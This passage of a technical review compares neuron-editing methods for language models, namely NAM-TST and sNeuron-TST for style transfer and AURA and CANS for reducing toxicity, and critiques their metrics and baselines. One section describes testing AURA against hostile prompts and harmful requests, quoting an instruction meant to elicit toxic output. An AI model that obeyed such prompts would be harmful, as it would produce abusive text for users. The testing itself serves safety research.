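| Shifted with the weight | 72.6 | 0.464 | 82.4 | 0.562 |

Editing these units seems to improve style a little without visibly harming content, although the gains are only 17 and 11 sentences out of 500. The experiment doesn't show that the weight protects content, because no condition gives the intertwined units the full shift. If the full shift also left BLEURT at 0.464, the weight would be unnecessary.

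Weighting each unit may be the wrong remedy. For example, if a state has two coordinates, and style varies along the direction (1, 1) and content along (1, −1), then changing one coordinate by itself changes both style and content, whatever the weight. To change only style, both coordinates have to change by the same amount.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) divided a language model's internal representation into a grammar part and a meaning part. They tested whether a sentence's closest match had the same grammatical template in the grammar part and was a paraphrase in the meaning part. They scored the advantage of the right part over the wrong one, where 0 means no advantage. Assigning individual coordinates to the two parts gave 0.33 for grammar and 0.16 for meaning. Rotating the representation first raised these scores to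 0.85 and 0.67. This was a retrieval test, so it doesn't establish that editing the rotated parts would separate grammar from meaning in generated text. Grammar is also only part of style.

Some attention heads have the same problem. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025) found strong coupling between style and truthfulness in these heads, and concluded that the two need separate editing directions.

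### The main results

Kong and colleagues tested NAM-TST on LLaMA-3 8B in eight directions. Each cell gives the score for sNeuron-TST first and NAM-TST second.

| Transfer | Style accuracy (%) | BLEURT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic to neutral | 55.36 / 70.42 | 0.157 / 0.508 | 85.65 / 95.34 |
| Neutral to toxic | 31.98 / 34.24 | 0.329 / 0.420 | 172.26 / 126.65 |
| Informal to formal | 80.80 / 92.60 | 0.073 / 0.678 | 90.79 / 62.67 |
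| Formal to informal | 14.40 / 28.00 | 0.478 / 0.567 | 81.46 / 69.97 |
| Shakespeare to modern | 73.40 / 82.40 | 0.324 / 0.562 | 151.71 / 109.98 |
| Modern to Shakespeare | 45.14 / 72.60 | 0.386 / 0.464 | 134.86 / 189.64 |
| Positive to negative | 77.93 / 82.80 | 0.199 / 0.589 | 174.46 / 159.64 |
| Negative to positive | 54.73 / 70.00 | 0.133 / 0.625 | 110.48 / 135.61 |

Style accuracy and BLEURT are both higher in every direction, with style accuracy up 12.4 points on average. Perplexity is lower in five directions and higher in three, including toxic to neutral. The higher perplexity from modern to Shakespeare may partly reflect successful style transfer, since GPT-2 assigns lower probability to older English.

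Kong and colleagues also say that the method reduces the gap between easy and hard directions, and that its gap is the smallest of all the neuron methods. Their figures support this only for authorship and sentiment. For formality, the gap is 64.6 points, compared with 61.8 for the entropy rule. For toxicity, it is 36.2 points, the largest of any method in the table, because detoxification improved much more than the reverse.

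### Two sets of measurements

The two columns of scores come from different evaluations. Kong and colleagues copied every baseline score, including those for unedited LLaMA-3, from Lai and colleagues, who had used public classifiers. Kong and colleagues trained their own classifiers on the relevant datasets. For formality, authorship and sentiment, they also used cleaned test sets, with 500 Yelp sentences per style instead of 1,000. For toxicity, the test sets have the same stated size and source, so the classifier is the main known difference.

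The measurements aren't comparable, and this is clearest for BLEURT. Unedited LLaMA-3 averages 0.24 over the eight directions in the copied scores. In the new evaluation, unedited Qwen-2.5-7B, another model of about the same size, averages 0.59. I doubt that one model preserves meaning so much better than the other when both often make only small changes. The edit barely affects BLEURT in the tests of $\lambda$ and of the weight, so it is unlikely to account for a rise from 0.157 to 0.508. That rise probably comes from a difference in how the two groups calculated the score, and I would not treat it as evidence about content.

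Kong and colleagues could easily have run a fair test by scoring a full set of rewrites from unedited LLaMA-3 with their own classifiers. They had at least some of these rewrites, since they print several.

They do seem to have done this for Qwen, whose scores don't appear in the earlier paper. Each cell gives the unedited model first.

| Transfer | Style accuracy (%) | BLEURT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
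| Toxic to neutral | 98.6 → 99.0 | 0.594 → 0.598 | 93.67 → 85.92 |
| Neutral to toxic | 39.7 → 57.6 | 0.541 → 0.497 | 89.69 → 105.43 |
| Informal to formal | 99.0 → 99.0 | 0.636 → 0.639 | 69.45 → 67.35 |
| Formal to informal | 39.2 → 45.0 | 0.592 → 0.589 | 54.07 → 54.66 |
| Shakespeare to modern | 87.5 → 92.2 | 0.587 → 0.584 | 88.71 → 87.70 |
| Modern to Shakespeare | 73.0 → 83.2 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 117.38 → 120.37 |
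| Positive to negative | 85.6 → 89.8 | 0.615 → 0.612 | 118.33 → 117.99 |
| Negative to positive | 68.6 → 71.4 | 0.621 → 0.622 | 101.22 → 98.26 |

This is the best evidence for NAM-TST. The average gain in style accuracy is 5.8 points, less than half the apparent gain over sNeuron-TST, and content and fluency hardly change in seven of the eight directions. The exception is neutral to toxic, which has the largest gain in style accuracy and the largest losses of content and fluency.

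For detoxification by rewriting, the result on Qwen is much less impressive than on LLaMA-3 because the unedited Qwen already succeeds on 98.6% of toxic sentences, leaving almost no room for improvement. The unedited Qwen also scores higher than the edited LLaMA-3 in seven of the eight directions, so switching models would have helped more than editing neurons did.

Even the Qwen comparison may favour the edit somewhat. The classifiers and the activation differences come from the same datasets, so both can reflect accidental features of that data. The risk is greatest for Yelp, whose positive and negative reviews are not rewrites of one another. If negative reviews mention waiting times more often, the shift may promote words about waiting, and the classifier may score those words as negative.

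### Prompting and supervised methods

Kong and colleagues compare NAM-TST with twelve supervised and prompting systems on the positive-to-negative Yelp task, again using copied baseline results. Seven of the twelve have higher style accuracy than NAM-TST's 83%. But NAM-TST has the highest combined score, 3.6, calculated as the cube root of style accuracy times content score divided by perplexity. Prompt-and-Rerank, which prompts the older model GPT-J for several candidates and picks the best, scores 3.4.

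The published scores match this formula if content is the average of two BLEU scores, which count shared word sequences. One compares the output with a human rewrite and the other compares it with the input, so copying the input raises half of the content score. NAM-TST's output overlaps with the input more than any rival's (61.1, against 48.3 for the next highest). If content were measured only against the human rewrites, NAM-TST's combined score would be 2.95 and Prompt-and-Rerank's would be 2.92.

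The lead also depends on a perplexity of 73, although the main results give 159.64 for what looks like the same experiment. With the higher figure, the combined score would fall to 2.8, in fifth place. The two figures may reflect different ways of averaging perplexity. In that case, the comparison is fair only if the copied baseline figures were averaged the same way as the 73. None of the competing methods prompts LLaMA-3 with examples, so the table can't show whether the edit is better than a good prompt for the same model.

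Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the last layer and that the strength of the shift needs careful tuning by experiment.

### Later methods

*DPN-LE* (2026) develops the idea further by shifting feed-forward neurons towards a personality trait, but it does not replicate NAM-TST. It selects neurons by activation and by the size of the difference between high-trait and low-trait text, and edits only 0.5% of neurons. It reports competitive personality control with substantially less damage to reasoning than earlier methods.

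Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, address the problem of unmatched text. They train a small add-on to the model for one style, run the same text through the model with and without it, and steer with the difference in activations. Because the text is the same, its content should largely cancel out. When they left out this step in a test on making explanations more complex, the difficulty score fell modestly, from 8.42 to 7.90.

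Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, offer a better-founded version of the weight for mixed units. They multiply the activation of every feed-forward neuron $j$ by its own factor:

$$\alpha_j = 1 + c\,\frac{g_j}{F_j + \delta}$$

The numerator $g_j$ measures how much scaling the neuron up would help the wanted behaviour, based on the probabilities of chosen words in the model's responses. $F_j$ measures how much scaling it would disturb the model's output on general text. The constant $c$ sets the overall strength, and $\delta$ prevents extreme values when $F_j$ is small. If two neurons have the same $g_j$ but one has a denominator four times as large, that one receives a quarter of the change.

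Unlike the weight in NAM-TST, this factor depends directly on how a neuron affects the output, and it can never move a helpful neuron in the wrong direction. Wu and colleagues used it on Qwen3-4B to reduce the share of prompts with toxic continuations from 19.17% to 1.00%, with no loss in average capability on their benchmarks. These benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, so it is unknown whether the same weighting would preserve a sentence's meaning in a rewrite.

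## Scaling down toxicity neurons in open-ended text

Continuation detoxification has no source text whose meaning must be preserved, but an edit can still make the model worse in other ways. The edited model may predict ordinary text less well, answer questions less accurately, or write continuations that don't follow from the prompt.

In 2024, Suau and colleagues compared three ways to edit the neurons that best detect toxic text: setting them to zero, scaling them all down by the same factor, and scaling each one down according to how well it detects toxicity. Later papers often use the third method, AURA, as a baseline, as Wu and colleagues did in the October 2026 paper that introduced CANS.

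Suau and colleagues measured toxicity as the share of 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. Perspective API can change without notice, so they replaced it with a public classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model. They measured damage by the edited model's perplexity on Wikipedia text and its scores on five tests of knowledge and common sense.

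### Zeroing and constant damping

The simplest method ranks neurons by AUROC and sets the top $k$ to zero. On MPT-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the best $k$ lowered the toxicity score only from 0.333 to 0.290, while perplexity rose from 5.98 to 6.04. Beyond about 2,000 neurons, both perplexity and toxicity rose. When Suau and colleagues zeroed every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5, perplexity exceeded 1,000, so the model could no longer predict ordinary text.

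They suspected that holding so many neurons at one value disrupts the later layers, which normally receive values that vary with the text. Damping reduces that variation but doesn't remove it.

On MPT-7B, a factor of 0.5 worked best and allowed edits to about 4,000 neurons. The best combination of factor and $k$ cut toxicity 2.3-fold and raised perplexity by 0.92. As a control, Suau and colleagues scaled down randomly chosen neurons in five runs. Perplexity rose but toxicity hardly changed, so damage to the model alone doesn't explain the drop in toxicity.

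Constant damping still requires searching for two numbers, and it fails if $k$ is too large. Applying the best factor to every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 again pushed perplexity above 1,000.

### A separate factor for each neuron

AURA removes the search by calculating the factor from the neuron's own score. For every neuron $m$ with an AUROC above 0.5, the factor is

$$\alpha_m = 1 - 2(\mathrm{AUROC}_m - 0.5)$$

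and all other neurons keep a factor of 1. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.8 gets $1 - 2(0.3) = 0.4$, so it keeps 40% of its value. A perfect detector would get 0. The strongest neurons in the models tested had factors of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so AURA never silenced a neuron completely.

AURA leaves a neuron that reaches 0.52 by chance with 96% of its value, so it can edit the same large set of neurons that ruined MPT-7B when edited with the other two methods. It cut toxicity 1.8-fold and raised perplexity by 0.34, both smaller changes than with well-tuned damping.

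Editing so many neurons may be necessary. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined models that DPO, a fine-tuning method, had made less toxic, and found that a small set of toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity.

Suau and colleagues describe AURA as free of hyperparameters, meaning settings that a user has to choose. They chose one rule for scaling down neurons and used it for every model. Under this rule, a neuron with an AUROC of 0.8 keeps 40% of its value, although the AUROC doesn't imply that percentage. Users also can't make the edit stronger or weaker, a drawback that *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) points out.

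### Folding the factor into the weights

This kind of edit needs no extra computation while the model runs, because a user can build the scaling factors into the weights. A linear layer computes $z = Wx + b$, where each row of $W$ produces one output. Multiplying output $m$ by $\alpha_m$ gives the same result as multiplying row $m$ of $W$ and entry $m$ of $b$ by $\alpha_m$.

AURA, however, applies the factor before the nonlinearity, which changes its effect. In a gated layer, it treats the gate and "up" parts of a neuron as separate units, each with its own factor. Neuron 1 of the toy layer in the first section had a gate input of 2, an "up" part of 1 and an activation of 1.762. The table shows how a factor of 0.4 affects this neuron.

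| What the factor 0.4 multiplies | Gate part | "Up" part | Amount of output vector added | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.762 | 1 | 1.762 | 100% |
| Gate vector | 0.552 | 1 | 0.552 | 31% |
| Gate and "up" vectors | 0.552 | 0.4 | 0.221 | 13% |
| Output vector | 1.762 | 1 | 0.705 | 40% |

If both parts have an AUROC of 0.8, the neuron loses 87% of its effect instead of 60%. AURA can also make a neuron more active. For example, scaling a gate input of −4 to −1.6 changes the gate part from −0.072 to −0.269, almost four times as large. CANS avoids both problems by scaling the output vector, so a factor of 0.4 leaves exactly 40% of the neuron's direct effect.

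### Results on seven models

The next table gives the toxicity score and then the Wikipedia perplexity. For zeroing, Suau and colleagues used the $k$ that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by less than 2.

| Model | Unedited | Zeroing, best $k$ | AURA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 / 29.07 | 0.348 / 28.90 | 0.289 / 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 / 9.00 | 0.346 / 8.99 | 0.180 / 9.52 |
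| Falcon-40B | 0.395 / 7.39 | 0.389 / 7.38 | 0.243 / 7.63 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 / 5.98 | 0.290 / 6.04 | 0.187 / 6.32 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 / 5.72 | 0.341 / 5.78 | 0.240 / 5.98 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.379 / 5.98 | 0.131 / 7.92 | 0.218 / 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 / 6.24 | 0.103 / 6.78 | 0.173 / 6.96 |

AURA lowered toxicity in every model, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2. The largest reduction was in Mistral-7B, where toxicity fell from 0.380 to 0.173 and perplexity rose from 6.24 to 6.96. The effect was stronger on non-toxic prompts. The share of prompts that led Mistral to produce at least one toxic continuation fell from 28% to 9% for non-toxic prompts, but only from 74% to 49% for toxic ones.

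The effect also appeared in later comparisons. When Wu and colleagues reran AURA on Llama 2 with the same kind of training comments, the score fell from 37.3% to 21.7%, close to the original drop from 37.9% to 21.8%.

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* tested newer models on 1,000 prompts. On Llama-3 8B, AURA lowered the rate of toxic continuations from 5.80% to 1.90% and raised Wikipedia perplexity from 9.06 to 9.52. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 65.3% to 65.5%. AURA roughly halved toxicity on the smaller Gemma-2 2B. Other steering methods, including the one in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), reduced toxicity further on both models.

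### Where zeroing did better

On Mistral-7B and Llama 2, zeroing produced much less toxic text than AURA, with slightly lower perplexity. Suau and colleagues still prefer AURA because the right $k$ differs from model to model. On the Falcon and MPT models, zeroing more neurons soon made toxicity rise again, so no value of $k$ helped much. Anyone using zeroing on a new model would have to search for $k$ again and might not find a good value.

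That is a fairly weak reason to accept a worse result, since the search involves only one number and no training. Choosing $k$ by the same toxicity score that the table reports favours zeroing somewhat, but is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.103 and 0.173.

Mistral-7B and Llama 2 are also the only two of the seven models with gated layers, and they had the two largest increases in perplexity under AURA, 0.72 and 1.98. No other model's perplexity rose by more than 0.52. Suau and colleagues mention the difference in layers without explaining its effect. The compounding in the toy example may be part of the reason, because it would make AURA's edit harsher than intended on these two models. Gated layers are now the common choice, so these two results are more relevant to current models than the other five.

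AURA harms these models' recall less than zeroing does, even though the two edits result in nearly equal perplexity. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 31.8% after zeroing but only to 46.4% after AURA. Mistral's fell from 59.3% to 52.8% after zeroing and to 56.7% after AURA.

### Lost knowledge and coherence

Averaged over all five tests, AURA seems almost free. Mistral's average went from 57.3% to 57.2%, and Llama 2's rose from 52.9% to 53.1%. (The main results table in the paper has the two Llama 2 figures the wrong way round.)

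The average combines losses on one test with gains on another. After AURA, Falcon-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 38.2% to 22.7%, while its accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, rose from 34.3% to 39.7%. TriviaQA is the only one of the five tests that requires the model to write an answer instead of choosing one, so it is the closest to open-ended writing.

Suau and colleagues attribute at least half of the TriviaQA drop to longer answers, since "Baltimore" is scored as correct but "The Orioles come from Baltimore" is not. When they counted these longer answers as correct, Falcon-7B's drop shrank from 15.5 points to about 9. By that count, longer answers explain about two fifths of the drop, and the rest is probably lost knowledge.

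Human readers also noticed a drawback. Suau and colleagues took 100 prompts for each model and had five annotators compare each edited continuation with an unedited one. The figures are percentages of comparisons.

| | AURA less toxic | Original less toxic | AURA more coherent | Original more coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 37 | 12 | 10 | 39 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 37 | 10 | 7 | 50 |
| Average of seven models | 35 | 14 | 14 | 32 |

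The annotators' toxicity judgments are good evidence that the drop in toxicity is real and not only something the classifier detects. But annotators preferred the original for coherence about as often as they preferred AURA for toxicity. For Llama 2, they judged half of the edited continuations less coherent. This loss of coherence would be hard to predict from the rise in Wikipedia perplexity, which was only one or two points.

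Suau and colleagues say that coherence drops more often when the edit reduces toxicity. Their breakdown implies that coherence fell in about 34% of those cases, compared with 26% of the cases where toxicity stayed the same, but it also fell in about 55% of the cases where toxicity rose. Removing toxic words therefore doesn't explain all of the lost coherence, since some edited continuations became both more toxic and less coherent.

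AURA also makes toxic text harder for the model to predict, raising Mistral's perplexity on toxic comments from 168 to 299. This is intended when the model is writing, but it could be a disadvantage if the same model had to recognise or rewrite such comments. Suau and colleagues did not test this.

### AURA with hostile instructions and images

Suau and colleagues also tested AURA on Falcon-7B-instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. Instructions to be kind or harmless reduced toxicity 1.28-fold on average. AURA alone reduced it 2.20-fold, and combining the two reduced it 2.35-fold, so the instructions added little to AURA's effect.

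AURA's edit also counteracted many hostile instructions. With the instruction "Complete the text, but don't say anything nice", it lowered the toxicity score from 0.684 to 0.272. Given the words "Giraffes are", the unedited model wrote that they are ugly or stupid, while the edited one wrote that they are large, hoofed mammals.

A request to sound like a combative, unethical and foolish person was much harder to counteract, and the score fell only from 0.767 to 0.697. Suau and colleagues suggest that the comments they used to find toxicity neurons don't cover ideas such as being foolish or unethical.

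*SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) extended AURA to models that take both images and text by recalculating the AUROC scores on examples that combine the two. In the main test, the share of harmful replies fell from 45.0% to 4.5%, with small losses in general ability and fluency. In a direct comparison, scaling factors calculated from text alone reduced harm equally well, but 161 of 313 replies were shorter than 50 tokens, compared with 3 using the recalculated factors.

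### Choosing factors under a limit on drift

AURA sets a neuron's scaling factor only by how well the neuron detects toxic text. Two neurons with an AUROC of 0.8 get the same factor even if only one is essential to ordinary writing. The CANS factor accounts for this difference, and its formula follows from a trade-off between the benefit and harm of scaling a neuron down.

Let $\alpha_j$ be the factor for neuron $j$ and $\Delta_j = \alpha_j - 1$ the change from its normal value. To measure the benefit, Wu and colleagues collect toxic continuations that the model itself wrote and mark the toxic words. They define a score $P$ that rises as those words become less likely:

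$$P = -\,\text{average of } \log p(\text{marked toxic word})$$

The gradient $g_j$ is the rate at which $P$ changes as $\alpha_j$ increases, starting from the unedited model. For small changes, the total gain is approximately

$$P(\Delta) - P(0) \approx \sum_j g_j \Delta_j$$

If $g_j$ is negative, strengthening the neuron would make toxic words more likely, so CANS should weaken it, and if $g_j$ is positive, CANS should strengthen it. CANS therefore strengthens some neurons, which AURA never does.

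The cost is the change in the model's predictions on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues have the unedited model continue passages from Wikipedia and compare the probabilities that the two versions assign to those continuations. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$K(\Delta) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_\Delta(y)}$$

Here $y$ is a continuation, $p$ is its probability under the unedited model and $p_\Delta$ its probability under the edited one. This divergence is zero without an edit and can never be negative, so the unedited model sits at the bottom of a valley where the slope is zero. Close to the bottom, the cost therefore depends on the squares and products of the changes:

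$$K(\Delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} F_{jk}\,\Delta_j\Delta_k$$

The numbers $F_{jk}$ form the Fisher information matrix. This matrix would have more than 100 billion entries for the smallest Llama 2, so CANS keeps only the diagonal. Each diagonal entry $F_j$ is the average squared gradient of a continuation's log-probability with respect to $\alpha_j$. The constant $\lambda$, written $\delta$ in the previous section, is the median of these entries.

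The problem is then to choose the changes that

$$\text{maximise } \sum_j g_j\Delta_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j (F_j+\lambda)\,\Delta_j^2 \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the budget for drift. At the best solution, a little more of the budget must buy the same gain whichever neuron receives it. Otherwise, moving some of the budget to a better neuron would increase the total. Changing $\Delta_j$ slightly adds $g_j$ to the gain and $(F_j+\lambda)\Delta_j$ to the cost per unit of change, so the ratio of these two must be the same for every neuron. This gives

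$$\Delta_j = c\,\frac{g_j}{F_j+\lambda}, \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{\sum_k g_k^2/(F_k+\lambda)}}$$

Substituting $\Delta_j$ into the constraint and using the whole budget gives $c$. For example, with a budget of 0.1, two neurons might promote toxic words equally, but the second matters more to ordinary text.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_j$ | −1 | −1 | |
| $F_j+\lambda$ | 1 | 4 | |
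| $g_j^2/(F_j+\lambda)$ | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| $\Delta_j$ | −0.4 | −0.1 | |
| Factor | 0.6 | 0.9 | |
| Gain | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cost | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

Here $c = \sqrt{0.2/1.25} = 0.4$. Scaling both neurons by 0.8 would also give a penalty of 0.1, but the gain would be only 0.4.

These formulas are reliable only for fairly small changes. At the largest budget for detoxifying Qwen3-4B, some factors differed from 1 by up to 42, so Wu and colleagues limited every factor to between 0.25 and 1.75. The limit affected at most 0.35% of neurons.

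Keeping only the diagonal is a cruder approximation because it ignores how neurons combine. If two neurons always have the same activation and output vector, scaling both down equally has twice the effect of scaling one. The true drift is then four times as large, but the diagonal formula gives only twice as much. Even so, in a test that halved 8,000 neurons at a time, nearly all the predictions of gain and drift were within 20% of the measured values.

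### How CANS compares with AURA

Wu and colleagues tested CANS on 600 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, followed by the average score on three tests of general ability. "Uniform scaling" halves each of the 8,000 neurons that the gradient ranks as most responsible for toxic words, without considering drift.

| Edit | Qwen3-4B | Llama 2 (7B) |
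|---|---|---|
| None | 19.17 / 74.48 | 37.33 / 36.48 |
| AURA, using the original kind of comments | 10.83 / 73.00 | 21.67 / 37.53 |
| AURA, using model-written continuations | 12.00 / 71.84 | 21.50 / 35.22 |
| Uniform scaling | 4.33 / 72.77 | 17.00 / 36.15 |
| CANS | 1.00 / 74.96 | 16.50 / 37.89 |

On Qwen3-4B, CANS reduced the number of prompts with toxic continuations from 115 to 6, while AURA reduced it to 65. The half-point gain in ability is within sampling error, since each of the three tests has only about 550 questions.

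The method worked much less well on Llama 2, where 99 prompts still led to toxic text. Uniform scaling left 102, so most of the reduction came from using the gradient to choose neurons. Accounting for drift mainly preserved the model's abilities. Wu and colleagues don't explain why Llama 2 remained so much more toxic than Qwen.

Their main comparison also makes AURA look more harmful to Llama 2 than it needs to be. For each method, they report the version with the lowest toxicity. The AURA version they report has an ability score of 35.22. The other version had only one more toxic prompt out of 600 and scored 37.53, above the unedited model. They also used the same test results to choose the strength of CANS, while AURA has no strength setting to tune. That could explain a small lead for CANS, but not the difference between its 6 toxic prompts and AURA's 65.

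Coherence is a bigger gap in the evidence, because Wu and colleagues report neither perplexity nor human ratings for the continuations. In the earlier experiments, AURA had little effect on average test scores, but readers found that it often made the text less coherent. CANS may avoid this because it explicitly limits drift, but the limit applies to continuations of Wikipedia passages, which are very different from the prompts in the toxicity test.

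CANS was less successful in some other uses. It reduced the success rate of harmful requests to an instruction-tuned Llama 3 from 14% to 1%, but the model's average ability fell by 3.56 points. On Qwen3-4B, it lowered the rate of untruthful answers only from 32.50% to 29.75%, and several other methods did slightly better.

AURA fared much worse with harmful requests. Their success rate fell to 0%, but only because the Llama 3 model could barely answer anything. Its average ability score dropped from 68.87 to 12.25. Suau and colleagues had expected AURA to work for any concept that a set of sentences could represent.

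### One classifier that selects data and judges results

Wu and colleagues used the same RoBERTa classifier to select the toxic continuations for calculating $g_j$ and to evaluate the edited model. CANS could therefore reduce the text that this classifier labels toxic without reducing other hostile text. It couldn't succeed by fitting individual test items, because the two stages used different prompts.

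Suppose a model writes 100 hostile continuations, 80 with crude words and 20 in polite language. If the classifier recognises only the crude ones, the polite ones never enter the data for $g_j$. An edit that removes 76 of the crude continuations and none of the polite ones would appear to reduce toxicity by 95%, but the true reduction would be 76%.

AURA's original results have a milder version of the same problem. Suau and colleagues wanted a classifier whose training data did not overlap with the comments they used to find neurons. But those comments came from the 2018 dataset released by Jigsaw, the Google team behind Perspective API, and they list that year's Jigsaw data as part of RoBERTa's training set.

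They justified the choice by the classifier's agreement with Perspective API, which was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers trained on other datasets scored between 0.01 and 0.47. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) argues that such agreement mostly shows that two systems label comments by the same scheme, which doesn't establish that the scheme measures toxicity well. Perspective has also been criticized for relying too heavily on swear words, according to *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025).

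Toxicity scores can differ considerably between judges. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* scored AURA's continuations with both the RoBERTa classifier and an instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B.

| Edited model | Reduction according to RoBERTa | Reduction according to Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 2.0-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Llama-3 8B | 3.1-fold | 1.8-fold |

Measured toxicity fell after the edit under both judges, but it fell less under the one unconnected to the Jigsaw labels. CANS depends on the classifier more directly than AURA does, so its 19-fold reduction on Qwen3-4B could shrink more under another judge. Rescoring the same continuations with a different model, or asking people to rate a sample of them, would test this without any new edits.

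## How much labelled data the methods use

CANS needs a classifier trained on labelled comments to find toxic text. The other neuron methods also depend on labels, though none of them fine-tunes the language model. Most use labelled text to choose neurons, and some need further trials to decide how many to edit or how strongly to edit them.

### What "zero-shot" and "training-free" mean

Lai and colleagues call their setting zero-shot because the prompt contains no examples and LLaMA-3 has not been fine-tuned for the task. However, sNeuron-TST still uses labelled examples to select neurons. One could also fine-tune a model on the 52,000 training sentences in their formality dataset, or put a few of them in a prompt.

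Other papers use "zero-shot" differently. Suau and colleagues report zero-shot scores for common sense, meaning that the test questions come without examples. The strictest of these uses is in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), where a zero-shot detector is a neuron that picks out harmful text without any labelled examples.

Wu and colleagues call activation steering in general "training-free", meaning that it doesn't update the weights over many rounds of gradient descent. A training-free method can still compute gradients and change the weights. CANS and NAM-TST both compute gradients, but only to score neurons, which took NAM-TST one to two hours on a single NVIDIA 3090, a consumer graphics card. CANS then writes its scaling factors into the weights.

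Kong and colleagues call NAM-TST unsupervised, which is harder to defend because it uses 500 pairs of source and target sentences. In their Yelp comparison, they group it with prompting systems that are given at most a handful of examples.

### What each method needs

| Method | Text for finding neurons | Setting the size of the edit | Help from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| sNeuron-TST | 18,000 to 100,000 training sentences per dataset, labelled by style | $k$ chosen on 500 to 2,000 validation sentences | Probably a style classifier to score the validation outputs |
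| NAM-TST | 500 source–target pairs, plus sentences for the content task | Trials of $\lambda$, then fixed at 5 | None |
| AURA | 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments | None | None |
| CANS | The model's own toxic responses, plus unlabelled general text | Trials of the drift budget | A toxicity classifier, and a language model to mark toxic words |

The number of sentences is a poor guide to what the data costs. A style label takes one judgement, while a ParaDetox pair takes paid rewriting and checking, so 500 pairs may cost more than several thousand labels. Tuning also takes computation, since trying all 20 values of $k$ on 2,000 validation sentences would mean generating 40,000 rewrites for each direction.

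Lai and colleagues correctly say that their rule doesn't need paired texts, but their toxicity, formality and authorship data came from paired datasets, so the texts in the two styles probably matched in content. Without that match, a rule can select neurons for a topic that is more common in one style. The full method raised style accuracy by an average of 4.3 points in the three paired datasets and 2.9 in the other three. The smaller gain without pairs is consistent with this problem, but six datasets are too few to rule out differences between the styles as the cause.

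Larger training sets weren't associated with larger gains. Average gains were 5.3 points for toxicity (18,000 sentences) and 5.5 for authorship (27,000), the two smallest sets, compared with 2.9 across the three sets of 100,000. The rule may well need far less text than Lai and colleagues used, but they didn't rerun it on a smaller sample.

### What happens with fewer examples

Kong and colleagues computed the average activation difference between two styles from increasingly large samples. The difference stabilised with about 100 examples for authorship and formality and about 500 for sentiment and toxicity, so they used 500 in every case.

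This test measured the stability of the average, not style accuracy or content. The average also ran over all units, whereas NAM-TST shifts each unit by its own difference. Errors in thousands of units partly cancel when averaged, so the average can settle well before the individual values do. If one unit's difference varies between pairs with standard deviation $s$, the error in its shift after $n$ pairs is about

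$$\lambda\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{5s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The noise is $0.22s$ with 500 pairs, $0.5s$ with 100 and $1.1s$ with 20. The large $\lambda$ amplifies the noise along with the style.

For AURA, a similar calculation gives a rough idea of how few comments would do. Take a neuron that can't distinguish toxic comments from others at all. With $m$ toxic and $n$ non-toxic comments, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

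$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

AURA scales down a useless neuron whenever its AUROC is above 0.5 by chance. The table shows how much activation useless neurons would lose on average, and the highest AUROC that chance alone would produce among 800,000 of them, roughly the number of units Suau and colleagues count in the smallest Llama 2. The figures are calculated as if the neurons were independent, which they are not.

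| Toxic / non-toxic comments | Standard error | Average activation lost | Highest AUROC by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 2,000 | 0.014 | 1.2% | 0.57 |
| 50 / 200 | 0.046 | 3.6% | 0.71 |
| 10 / 40 | 0.103 | 8.2% | 0.94 |

The strongest real toxicity neurons have an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9. With 500 toxic comments, these scores are far above what chance would produce, and they probably still would be with 50. With 10, some neurons unrelated to toxicity would score as high by chance, and AURA would dampen them just as strongly. A tenth of the data might therefore be enough for AURA, as long as the smaller sample still covered the main kinds of toxic language. Suau and colleagues' failure with the instruction to sound combative and unethical suggests that a shrinking sample may stop covering those kinds before it becomes too small to distinguish real toxicity neurons from chance.

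### Text from another domain

Lai and colleagues found and tested their neurons on different parts of the same dataset, so their results don't establish that neurons found using Yelp reviews would change the sentiment of other text, such as emails.

The evidence for AURA is better. Suau and colleagues identified its neurons using Wikipedia comments and tested the edit on sentences from the wider web. They also ran HONEST, which counts hurtful completions, such as those containing derogatory terms from a fixed lexicon. The HONEST score fell in all seven models, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. HONEST doesn't use the RoBERTa classifier, so this is also some evidence that the drop in toxicity doesn't depend on that classifier.

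Human-labelled comments may not be essential. When Wu and colleagues gave AURA continuations written by the model itself, it suppressed toxicity about as well as it did with human-labelled comments, though average ability fell by one or two points. SGM's text-only factors also suppressed harmful text but made many replies very short.

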